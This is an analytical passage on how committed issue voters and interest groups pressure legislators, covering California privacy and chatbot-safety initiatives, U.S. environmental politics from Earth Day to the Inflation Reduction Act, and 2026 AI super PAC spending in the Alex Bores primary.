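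Industries can use the same method. On the day the privacy law passed, the legislature banned new local taxes on soda until 2031. Beverage companies had paid to qualify an initiative that would have made it much harder for cities and counties to raise any tax, and they withdrew it in exchange for the ban. Legislators who disliked the ban voted for it because they thought the initiative would be worse.

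### What Proposition 24 locked in

Companies asked for many changes to the privacy law in 2019. The legislature made some, including a temporary exemption for data about employees, but rejected most of the larger ones. Mactaggart concluded that the law would never be safe while a simple majority could rewrite it. He put a second initiative, Proposition 24, on the November 2020 ballot and this time refused to withdraw it as part of a deal. It passed with 56.2% of the vote.

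Proposition 24 lets the legislature amend the privacy law by simple majority, but only if the changes are consistent with and advance the law's purpose of protecting consumers' privacy. Legislators can therefore strengthen the law fairly easily, but only voters can clearly weaken it, because courts can strike down amendments that do. The initiative also created a state privacy agency with its own budget of at least $10 million a year, and gave people the right to correct their data and to limit the use of sensitive information such as their health or exact location.

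Large technology companies, which had been ready to fight in 2018, mostly stayed out of this campaign. The best-known opponents were civil liberties and consumer groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union's California branches. They thought the measure was too weak and objected that companies could still charge more to customers who refused to share their data, but they had almost no money. Winning 56% of the vote against them does not show that the measure would have passed against the kind of opposition the food labels faced.

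California's privacy protections have mostly lasted, though Congress could still override them. In 2022 a U.S. House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy bill that would have overridden much of California's law, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected to the loss of her state's protections, and the bill never reached the floor.

The initiative gave less protection against weak regulations. In 2024 the privacy agency proposed broad rules on how companies use software, including AI, to make decisions about people. Business groups protested, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for changes, and in 2025 the agency adopted a much narrower version. Mactaggart, by then on the agency's board, also thought the draft went too far.

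### Chatbots and children in California

In October 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to make companies meet safety requirements before offering minors companion chatbots (AI programs that simulate friendship or romance). Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents about media, sponsored the bill and blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). In his veto letter, as quoted by GovTech, Newsom said he was concerned that the bill would in effect ban minors from using chatbots.

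A governor cannot veto an initiative. Common Sense soon announced one with similar provisions, plus a ban on student smartphones in schools. In December, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed its own initiative, which largely repeated a weaker law that Newsom had already signed. According to CalMatters (2026), each initiative specified that if both passed, the one with more yes votes would win. Critics said OpenAI was trying to block stronger rules. A second measure could also have confused voters, who might then have rejected both.

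On January 9, 2026, Common Sense and OpenAI merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required developers to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits, and stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children or claiming to be sentient. The merged version left out the smartphone ban and a rule against letting minors use chatbots capable of sexual conversation, CalMatters reported. The attorney general would have enforced the act with financial penalties, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). OpenAI promised at least $10 million for the campaign, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

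Both sides had reasons to avoid a vote. In a 2025 survey that Klaus and colleagues described, 46% of Californians were concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43% were not, so Common Sense could not count on the kind of early lead that the labeling campaigns had. OpenAI faced lawsuits from bereaved families and would have had to campaign against a children's charity.

The merger divided the people who had worked for AB 1064. Two groups that had sponsored earlier technology laws warned legislators that the measure covered only "severe harms" and could shield companies from responsibility for children's mental distress. John Bennett, who led one of the groups, told reporters that sponsors usually start with a very strong text and bargain it down in the legislature. Common Sense had made its concessions before that bargaining began. Bennett also pointed out that later changes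 would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Mactaggart had used a limit on amendments to keep the industry from weakening strict rules, but the same kind of limit on this measure would have made its weaker rules harder to strengthen.

The measure needed 874,641 signatures because it would have amended the state constitution. It did not appear on the November ballot. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, had said at the launch that he would prefer a law from the legislature. In March, the group's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) endorsed a new bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Buffy Wicks and Steve Padilla. Critics continued to press OpenAI to formally withdraw the initiative. Adam Billen of Encode, an AI policy group, called leaving an initiative pending,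 with money in the campaign committee, "a common tactic in California," according to a news report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

The new bill, SB 1119, became known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak to Newsom about the bill in late August, according to a Politico story cited in Novak's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (2026). The legislature passed the bill on August 31, by 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, and Newsom signed it on September 10. OpenAI publicly supported the final version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

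Much like the merged initiative, Adam's Law includes age checks, independent audits and limits on advertising to children. It is stricter because, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, families can sue over several kinds of violation, including harmful outputs and failures to notify parents. In 2018, by contrast, legislators removed most of the right to sue from Mactaggart's proposal.

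It is difficult to know how much the initiatives contributed. Legislators had already passed AB 1064 in 2025, before Common Sense announced its initiative, so they did not need a threat to act. Newsom was the obstacle, and he may have found it easier to sign a bill that OpenAI supported. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, described that support as part of a larger change. OpenAI had argued against state AI laws a year earlier, and by 2026 it was helping to write them. The prospect of an initiative was one reason to negotiate, but the Raine family's lawsuit and the publicity around it were probably at least as important. The companies also benefited from the talks. Anthropic, another AI developer, negotiated an exemption because it does not allow users under 18.

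None of this restricts the development of frontier AI, but other initiatives proposed in California would have. CalMatters described one that would have let a state commission slow or stop the development of AI models if its members suspected a catastrophic risk to Californians. Two more, aimed at nonprofits that become for-profit companies, as OpenAI planned to do, would have created a commission with the power to shut down models. None of the three reached the November ballot.

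Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no political campaign experience, filed two initiatives to create state watchdogs for AI companies. He said he wrote them with help from chatbots and wanted only to draw attention to the issue. OpenAI asked the state's campaign finance regulator to investigate his connections after finding that his stepsister worked at Anthropic, which itself opposed the measures. Oldham withdrew them in February 2026, blaming "threats and intimidation," mainly from OpenAI, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). He won no concessions in return. Collecting enough signatures would have cost millions of dollars, and he had no campaign to raise the money.

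## Environmental and climate voters

Between 1970 and 1973, Congress passed strict laws on air pollution, water pollution and endangered species, most of them almost unanimously. It has never taxed or capped the country's carbon dioxide emissions, and in 2025 it undid much of its one large climate law. Polls have shown wide concern about both pollution and climate change. But in 1970 both parties competed for voters who cared about pollution, while most people who now vote on climate already support the Democrats.

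### Earth Day and the "Dirty Dozen"

The 1968 presidential candidates said almost nothing about the environment. By 1970, Americans told Harris pollsters that pollution was the most serious problem in their communities, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Big Agenda*. They could see and smell much of it. Los Angeles had thick smog, a river in Cleveland had caught fire, and an oil well had fouled the beaches of Santa Barbara.

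Senator Gaylord Nelson, a Wisconsin Democrat, hired Denis Hayes, a 25-year-old Harvard student, to organize a national day of teaching about the environment. Hayes recalled in the Harvard Gazette's *How Earth Day gave birth to environmental movement* (2020) that student activists weren't interested. Most of the letters to Nelson's office came from college-educated women with young children, so Hayes's staff turned to community groups instead. The United Auto Workers printed the organizers' newsletters and paid the postage. About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day on April 22, 1970.

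That fall the organizers campaigned against 12 members of the House, whom they called the "Dirty Dozen." They chose incumbents with poor environmental records who had won their last election narrowly. Each district also had a serious local environmental problem and an active Earth Day group. The campaign cost about $50,000, and seven of the 12 lost. The first to lose was George Fallon of Baltimore, the Democratic chairman of the House Public Works Committee, whom Paul Sarbanes beat in the primary. Legal Planet's *The Dirty Dozen Rides Again?* (2019) credits Fallon's defeat with making the environment a voting issue.

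Hayes says that the number of people voting mainly on the environment exceeded the margin in the seven races, but he cites no voter survey. The organizers had deliberately picked incumbents who were already vulnerable, so some would probably have lost anyway. Fallon was 68 and had held his seat since 1945. According to HuffPost's *Earth Day 2017*, five of the other defeated incumbents were Republicans, in a year when their party lost House seats overall.

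### The Clean Air Act and the 1970 election

Hayes also says that Congress was "running scared" of the Dirty Dozen campaign when it passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, but the dates mostly contradict him. The House passed its bill by 375 to 1 on June 10, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > House > Vote 268*, before the campaign started. The Senate passed a stricter version by 73 to 0 on September 22, according to the Congressional Record (1970). Fallon had lost his primary a week earlier, but the other six defeats came later.

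The Senate bill gave carmakers until 1975 to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90%, with at most one extra year. The House bill had no such deadline, so negotiators from the two chambers had to agree on a single text. Daniels, Follett and Davis describe in *The Making of the Clean Air Act* how the House negotiators accepted the deadline just before the November election, then acted afterward as though they had never agreed. Senator Edmund Muskie, a Maine Democrat who led the Senate side, said he would rather let the bill die than weaken it, and the House side gave way in December.

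The House negotiators were less willing to accept a strict law after the election than before it, which suggests that the approaching election had put more pressure on them than the Dirty Dozen defeats did. This fits the Senate gun votes, where members shifted toward a committed minority late in their terms. White House officials also expected the pressure to ease after the election. In October, Ken Cole, an aide to President Nixon, wrote that if Congress waited until then, the White House would have "a little more freedom to maneuver." The defeats may still have helped in December, but Muskie's aide Leon Billings, who gave the fullest account of those talks, credited Muskie.

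Competition between Nixon and Muskie also helps explain the law's strictness. Muskie, a likely opponent for Nixon in 1972, led him in a national poll in December 1970. Nixon told his staff not to try to "out-clean" Muskie, because they could not, but he did not want to leave the issue to him. He signed an environmental law on the first day of 1970 and then proposed national air standards. Another aide, John Whitaker, warned that publicly opposing the Senate's version would make Nixon look soft on pollution. Daniels and his coauthors note that the legal scholar E. Donald Elliott and his colleagues argued that this contest produced a stricter law than either man would have preferred.

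Earth Day seems to have influenced Nixon. According to Hayes, the former White House aide John Ehrlichman told him that Nixon decided to create the Environmental Protection Agency while watching the Earth Day crowds on television. John Lindsay, New York's Republican mayor and a rival of Nixon's, was speaking to the largest crowd. Hayes heard the story years later over dinner, so the details may be unreliable.

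Voters also seemed willing to accept some job losses to reduce pollution. In a White House poll from May 1971, 79% called air and water pollution very important, and 45% supported closing polluting plants even if many of their neighbors lost their jobs, while a smaller share opposed it.

The Dirty Dozen campaign may have had more effect on later laws. In October 1972, three weeks before an election, Congress overrode Nixon's veto of the Clean Water Act by 52 to 12 in the Senate and 247 to 23 in the House. But most of those members held safe seats, and a campaign against 12 people could not have threatened them all. A better test would compare the votes of members in districts like those of the seven who lost with the votes of members in safer districts, before and after November 1970. Hayes's account doesn't include this comparison.

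The Clean Air Act has lasted, although regulators and Congress postponed the 1975 car deadline several times. In 1990 Congress voted to strengthen the act, 401 to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate, and a Republican president supported the change.

### What a scorecard can show

Environmental leaders founded the League of Conservation Voters (LCV) in 1970 to work in elections, and it has graded members of Congress ever since. According to LCV's *Methodology*, experts from more than 20 organizations choose which votes to score. A member's annual score is the percentage of scored votes on which the member voted for the environment. A missed vote counts as a vote against the environment unless the member was absent for a reason such as family leave or a disaster. Senator John McCain scored 0% in 2007 because he missed all 15 scored votes while running for president.

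Lifetime scores count every vote equally, so years with many votes matter more. A member who votes the LCV's way on all 10 votes one year and on 10 of 40 the next has a lifetime score of 40%, although the two annual scores average 62.5%. The LCV occasionally counts a vote twice to show its importance. When leaders keep a bill off the floor, the LCV sometimes scores members on whether they cosponsored it.

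A scorecard informs voters and also helps an organization decide where to spend money. The LCV's scores are "a key data point" in its decisions to help or oppose incumbents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Conservation Group Rates Lawmakers Amid Energy Policy Debates*.

A score is less useful as a measure of a legislator's environmental views. It depends on which votes the experts choose, and the LCV also scores votes on issues like voting rights and worker protection. A Republican who supports clean energy but follows the party on election rules loses points. The score also doesn't show whether a member voted out of conviction or fear, or what the member did to a bill in committee.

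Voters learn most from scorecards when members of the same party vote differently. In 2017, 46 Republican senators scored 0%, and the party's senators averaged 1% (Eos, *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*). On the 2025 scorecard, which covered 66 votes, 118 Democrats scored 100% (Cama (2026), *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard*). Voters could have guessed most of these scores from party alone.

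### The climate bill that never reached a Senate vote

In June 2009 the House passed a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions through cap and trade. The government would have set a falling limit on total emissions and issued permits that companies could buy and sell. The vote was 219 to 212. Eight Republicans voted for the bill and 44 Democrats voted against it, many from districts that depended on coal, farming or heavy industry.

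The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats had 59 seats after January 2010, and several of their senators opposed it. Lindsey Graham, the only Republican helping to write a Senate version, left the talks in April. In July the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill without holding a vote, so climate voters had no roll call showing which senators to blame.

The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that environmental groups had concentrated on bargaining with companies and congressional leaders in Washington. They had few local organizations that could pressure undecided members of Congress, while conservatives in the new Tea Party movement were filling town meetings. Lobbying also hurt the bill, lowering its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, as estimated by the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode. With unemployment near 10%,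 many voters also worried about higher energy costs.

Opposing the cap-and-trade bill could win votes. In October 2010 Joe Manchin, the Democratic candidate for Senate in West Virginia, fired a rifle at a copy of the bill in a television advertisement. He won in a year when Democrats lost 63 House seats.

### Two carbon prices on the Washington State ballot

Supporters of a carbon price then tried ballot initiatives. The first in the country, Washington's I-732, came from Carbon Washington, a small group led by the economist Yoram Bauman. He hoped to win over moderates and conservatives by using the revenue to cut other taxes. The Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a coalition of environmental, labor and social justice groups, wanted to spend the revenue on clean energy and poorer communities. The two groups could not agree on a compromise, and most of the Alliance's members opposed I-732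 or, like the Sierra Club, declined to support it. After I-732 lost, the Alliance wrote its own initiative, I-1631.

| | I-732 (2016) | I-1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per ton of carbon dioxide | $15, then $25 after six months, rising 3.5% a year to $100 | $15, rising $2 a year until the state met its climate goals |
| Use of the money | Lower sales and manufacturing taxes, and rebates for low-income workers | 70% for clean air and energy, 25% for water and forests, 5% for communities |
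| Voted yes | 40.75% | 43.44% |
| Supporters spent | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Opponents spent | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |

BP gave $13.15 million to defeat I-1631, and two other oil companies, Phillips 66 and Andeavor, gave another $13.3 million. Their money may have hurt I-1631, but opposition spending cannot explain why I-732 lost by 18 points in 2016, when its supporters outspent opponents by more than two to one. The split among environmental groups probably lost I-732 some votes, but the united campaign for I-1631 two years later gained fewer than three points.

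Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, compared results in about 6,000 precincts and found that I-1631 did 3.3 points better than I-732 in liberal precincts and 0.7 points worse in conservative ones. They estimated that the carbon price would cost the average person $266 a year, and found that voters put little value on the tax cuts or green spending that came with it. Because expected costs were similar everywhere, they explain why the average precinct voted no but not the large differences between precincts. Ideology, measured by votes on other ballot measures, accounted for about 90% of those differences.

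The economists also surveyed people across the country on the day before the 2018 election and on election day. They asked Washington residents about I-1631 and people elsewhere about the same measure in their own state. After accounting for ideology and demographics, support was 20 points lower in Washington. The same people showed no such gap on 11 other environmental policies, so the economists attributed it to Washington's two campaigns. The exact figure is uncertain because the respondents were online volunteers, but the food-label initiatives lost support in a similar way. The economists forecast that I-1631 would fail in every other state that allows initiatives, coming closest to passing in Massachusetts with 49.1%.

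Washington State's legislature adopted a cap on emissions with tradable permits in 2021. In November 2024, 62% of voters rejected an initiative to repeal it. By then the state was already spending the permit revenue, and because the initiative was a repeal, unsure voters who voted no protected the carbon price instead of blocking it.

### The Sunrise Movement and the Inflation Reduction Act

The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group founded in 2017, focused on changing the Democratic Party. In November 2018, a week after Democrats won the House, its members occupied Nancy Pelosi's office to demand a Green New Deal, a program of public spending on clean energy and jobs. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won a seat after beating a senior Democrat in a primary, joined them. She and Senator Ed Markey introduced the idea as a nonbinding resolution in February 2019. When Republicans forced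 a Senate vote the next month, 57 senators voted no and none voted yes. Most Democrats voted "present" to avoid taking a position.

Primaries gave Sunrise more influence. In 2020 its volunteers helped Markey beat his challenger, Joe Kennedy III, by about 55% to 45%. In the presidential primaries Sunrise endorsed Bernie Sanders and gave Joe Biden's climate plan an F. Once Biden had effectively won the nomination, he put Sunrise's director, Varshini Prakash, on a panel to revise his policies. In July he proposed spending $2 trillion over four years, up from $1.7 trillion over ten. Electoral pressure is a plausible explanation for the increase, because Biden needed young left-wing voters who might have stayed home. But the pandemic had also made Democrats in general more willing to accept large spending programs.

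Democrats used budget reconciliation to avoid a filibuster, so they needed all 50 of their senators. Manchin rejected a larger bill in December 2021 and agreed to a smaller one the following July. The Inflation Reduction Act passed the Senate 51 to 50 and the House 220 to 207, with no Republican votes. It provided about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits for things like wind farms, solar panels and electric cars. Manchin insisted that it also require the government to offer new areas for oil and gas drilling.

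Sunrise had helped make climate a priority for Democratic leaders, but it had no way to threaten Manchin. West Virginia had voted for Trump by 39 points in 2020, and a primary challenger from the left would have had little chance of holding the seat. The new law offered people money for using clean energy and did not charge most of them for using fossil fuels, so it avoided the problem that had defeated the carbon-price initiatives.

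Supporters expected the tax credits to survive because much of the new investment went to Republican districts. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal them all. Congress nevertheless passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in July 2025. It ended the credits for electric cars that September and phased out those for new wind and solar projects, but kept others, including those for nuclear power and batteries. None of the 18 who were still in Congress voted against it. They may have secured some of the exceptions, but they evidently thought opposing Trump was riskier than losing factories in their districts. The credits were also easy to undo because Republicans could use reconciliation, as Democrats had to pass them, and needed only 51 Senate votes.

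### Finding environmentalists who don't vote

The Environmental Voter Project, a nonprofit, tries to get environmentalists who seldom vote to vote regularly, rather than persuading more people to care about the climate. According to its *Why We Do It*, the project uses statistical models to identify registered voters who are likely to be environmentalists. It then selects those who seldom vote, using public records that show whether people voted but not whom they voted for. Staff and volunteers contact them before every local, state and federal election, hoping that voting will become a habit. Candidates mostly ignore people who rarely vote, so the project expects politicians to take environmentalists more seriously once they vote regularly.

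The Environmental Voter Project tests its messages in randomized trials, contacting voters chosen at random. It reported that a mix of calls, texts and mail raised turnout by 1.0 percentage point in New York's June 2025 primary. A single letter raised turnout by 0.4 points in Texas, according to the project's *November 2023 Experiment Testing Impact of Trending Norms Mail*. The largest of these effects, 3.9 points, came in Denver's 2023 mayoral runoff, according to the project's *Our year-round impact*.

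The project reported these results itself, but random assignment makes the turnout figures fairly credible. Its claim that it helped turn 241,434 environmentalists in Colorado into consistent voters is weaker, since some of them would have started voting anyway.

The Environmental Voter Project contacted more than 1.7 million voters in 226 elections in 2023, according to its *Mobilization Report*. If it raised turnout among them by one percentage point, it added about 17,000 votes, or an average of 75 per election. That could decide a town council seat but very few races for Congress. Each new voter moves the margin only half as much as a voter who switches candidates. The trials also don't show whether the new voters chose candidates because of climate policy, or whether any official changed position.

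### The cost of voting with one party

Ahead of the 2026 midterms, 66% of registered voters who supported Democratic candidates for Congress called environment and climate policy very important to their vote, compared with 15% of those who supported Republicans, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Of the 16 issues in the survey, only investigations into Trump had a wider gap than this 51-point one. The gap on AI was 20 points.

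If the two parties had equal numbers of supporters, about four in five people who called climate very important would back Democrats. These Democratic climate voters have influence mainly in their own party's primaries, as Sunrise did and as committed gun owners do in the Republican Party, though they can also choose not to vote in the general election. The 15% is not a reliable count of Republicans who want action on climate, because some of them may care about the issue but want fewer rules.

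Republican legislators have had more reason to fear primary voters who oppose climate action than those who support it. As of 2019, Legal Planet's writer knew of no incumbent who had won or lost a race mainly because of climate change. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, was a near exception. He told voters that he accepted climate science, proposed a carbon tax, and lost his 2010 primary runoff by 71% to 29%. His vote for the 2008 bank bailout had also angered many of the same people, but Inglis attributed his loss to his position on climate.

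## The 2026 primaries: AI super PACs and the Alex Bores race

A primary like the one Inglis lost is usually the easiest election in which to unseat a member of Congress. In midterm years only about a fifth of eligible Americans vote in primaries, so committed voters can make up a larger share of the vote than in November. Suppose 2,000 people in a district will choose a candidate based on AI alone. If they all vote in both elections, they make up 2.5% of 80,000 primary voters but only 0.5% of 400,000 November voters.

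Money also buys more in a primary. In that example, a million dollars pays for $12.50 of advertising per voter, compared with $2.50 in November. Primary voters can't choose by party label and may know little else about the candidates. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) reports that the parties' own super PACs could match most outside groups but rarely spend large sums in primaries. In 2026 two networks of super PACs tried to use these advantages, one to resist strict AI regulation and the other to promote it.

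### A model from the cryptocurrency industry

Both networks followed Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to a CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. It supported friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against a few opponents, mostly on ads about subjects other than cryptocurrency. In California's Senate primary, it spent about $10 million on ads accusing Katie Porter, a Democratic representative, of taking money from large corporations, and she finished third. Fairshake then spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost his seat, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

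Fairshake's ads could work without mentioning cryptocurrency, because voters only had to reject the candidate, and other legislators would know who had paid for the ads and why. In July 2025 Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted, and many Democrats voted for it. Some may have done so out of fear of Fairshake, but the president also supported the bill. Brown won a Senate seat again in November 2026.

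### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future started in August 2025. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been a spokesman for Fairshake. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, from HR NEWS, lists Leading the Future's largest donors as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million together with his wife, Anna.

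Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose the pro-AI super PAC (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios (2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, gave $20 million of that and another $20 million in July.

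| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democratic candidates | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republican candidates | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Position on state AI laws | Replace them with one national framework | Stop Congress and the president from blocking them |

Both networks say they support AI safeguards, but they disagree mainly over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Leading the Future promises to back candidates who favor a "national regulatory framework," a phrase NOTUS called an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own laws. Build American AI urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would preempt state laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker*. Public First Action opposes such efforts,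 and Reuters (2026) reported that the group was backing Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who had fought a ban on state AI laws.

Neither network campaigned for a general halt to frontier AI. In its July statement, Anthropic (2026) said governments should be able to "slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also wanted to keep the United States ahead of its rivals in AI. Voters who wanted a pause could therefore prefer Public First's candidates, but could not expect most of those candidates to support a pause.

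### Whom the two groups represent

Public First's position polls better than its opponents', and Carson has said that he needs less money than they do because the public agrees with him. But unlike the National Rifle Association, which has millions of members, both AI networks depend on a few wealthy donors. Neither has shown that it can bring out a bloc of single-issue voters.

It is also hard to tell exactly who pays for the candidate ads. Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its donations to influence elections, a restriction that became public only after journalists asked whether the first gift complied with the rules for government contractors. Anthropic's money can still help indirectly. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that a nonprofit of this kind must usually keep election work below half of its spending. If the group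 spends all $40 million from Anthropic on public education, it can therefore spend almost $40 million on elections from other donors, whom it does not have to name.

Leading the Future discloses its main donors, but it passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

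The ads also did little to make AI matter more to voters. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Public First's super PACs also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience. A legislator who wins with such ads has a reason to please the donor, but the win gives them no evidence that voters care about AI.

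### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a computer scientist and New York State Assembly member, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law requiring frontier AI developers to take safety measures. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary to replace Jerry Nadler, a retiring Manhattan congressman. The district is so Democratic that the primary was likely to decide the seat (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

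Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and a former aide to Nadler, was the favorite. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul had endorsed him, and he had also cosponsored the RAISE Act.

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November. In an early ad, it warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. It later attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose contracts with immigration authorities many Democrats dislike. But Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was himself a donor to Leading the Future. Bores used the attacks in his campaign and told Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that his opponents "sound terrified."

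The attacks also brought in money for Bores, much of it near the end of the race.

| Source of outside money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | For Lasher | At least $10 million |
| Public First's network | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
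| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and others in the AI safety movement | For Bores | $2.5 million |

These figures come from Transformer, and federal filings support the one for Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports from those filings that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $13 million for Public First. A Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV Profit put Public First's spending at $15 million, a figure that may come from the group's own accounts.

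Outside groups and donors, including Michael Bloomberg, spent about $18 million to help Lasher or hurt Bores and about $19 million to help Bores, so neither side had a large spending advantage. Many reports described the race as a $27 million contest between AI companies, but that total leaves out Bloomberg's money.

Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, as saying that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. An independent poll in April showed him nine points behind. In May, the polls showed a gap of four points or less, and he led in some of them.

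On June 23, 2026, Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, with most ballots counted. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10.8%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

### Reading the result

Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, who lost to Lasher by four points. Its ads may have decided the race, since moving one voter in 50 from Bores to Lasher would account for the whole margin. But Lasher had been the favorite from the start, with the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and a billionaire, and he might have won by more if Leading the Future had stayed out.

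The day before the vote, Kelsey Piper made a version of that argument in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), writing that the crypto industry's methods don't work for AI. A likely reason, which Weigel had already pointed out, is that few Americans own cryptocurrency, while many are angry about AI. Voters had little reason to care if crypto investors opposed a candidate, but Manhattan Democrats may have liked Bores more when they learned that AI investors and Trump donors opposed him.

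The betting odds give this argument only limited support. On Kalshi, a prediction market, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% in November to 31% on the day before the election. Lasher's rose too, from 61% to 68%, and both gained at the expense of the other candidates, whose combined chance fell from 29% to 1%. Some of that would have happened in any crowded primary as voters settled on the two strongest candidates. Bores also had $19 million of advertising behind him, so nobody can say how much of his rise came from the attacks and how much from the money that followed them.

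The vote is weak evidence of what Democrats in the district thought about regulating AI, because the two leading candidates had both supported the same state law. Lasher also wanted a national moratorium on building data centers. Voters who cared only about AI safety had a reason to prefer Bores, who had made it the center of his campaign, but choosing Lasher did not mean opposing regulation. Few people seem to have considered AI a top issue anyway. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 Americans found that AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

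Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat Bores, the sponsor of an AI law, and the winner, Lasher, was one of the law's cosponsors. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies he would not be "taking my cues from either of you." Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant as a signal to other politicians. Legislators may have concluded from Bores's defeat that supporting an AI bill is safer than leading the campaign for it.

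That kind of threat works only while few legislators are willing to sponsor strict AI bills. A fund of $100 million could pay for about 12 campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores. If 50 legislators sponsored such bills, most would never face a campaign that expensive, though each might still worry about being one of the 12.

By the end of the race, candidates and super PACs were treating AI money as a liability. Leading the Future attacked Bores for his support from rival AI groups. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his state Senate primary the day Bores lost, after criticizing AI super PACs and refusing a White House request to drop his AI transparency bill. Calvin later said, in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of Leading the Future. His group, Encode, campaigns for AI rules and benefits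 if legislators believe him.

### Why win rates mislead

After the general election, with two races still uncalled, Bloomberg News reported that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First had won, compared with 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future. These win rates, 59% and 85%, reflect which candidates the groups chose more than how many votes they changed.

Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance. On average, 41 of the 48 will win even if the group's money has no effect. A second group could back 17 candidates who each have a 50% chance and raise that chance to 60%. Only about ten would win, but one or two of them would have lost without the group's money.

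Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. Its riskier choices did worse. The Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana each received more than $500,000 in support from the group and lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Public First's record partly reflects its candidates' parties. By July its candidates had won every primary it entered except Bores's, but several of its Republicans then lost in a good year for Democrats, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

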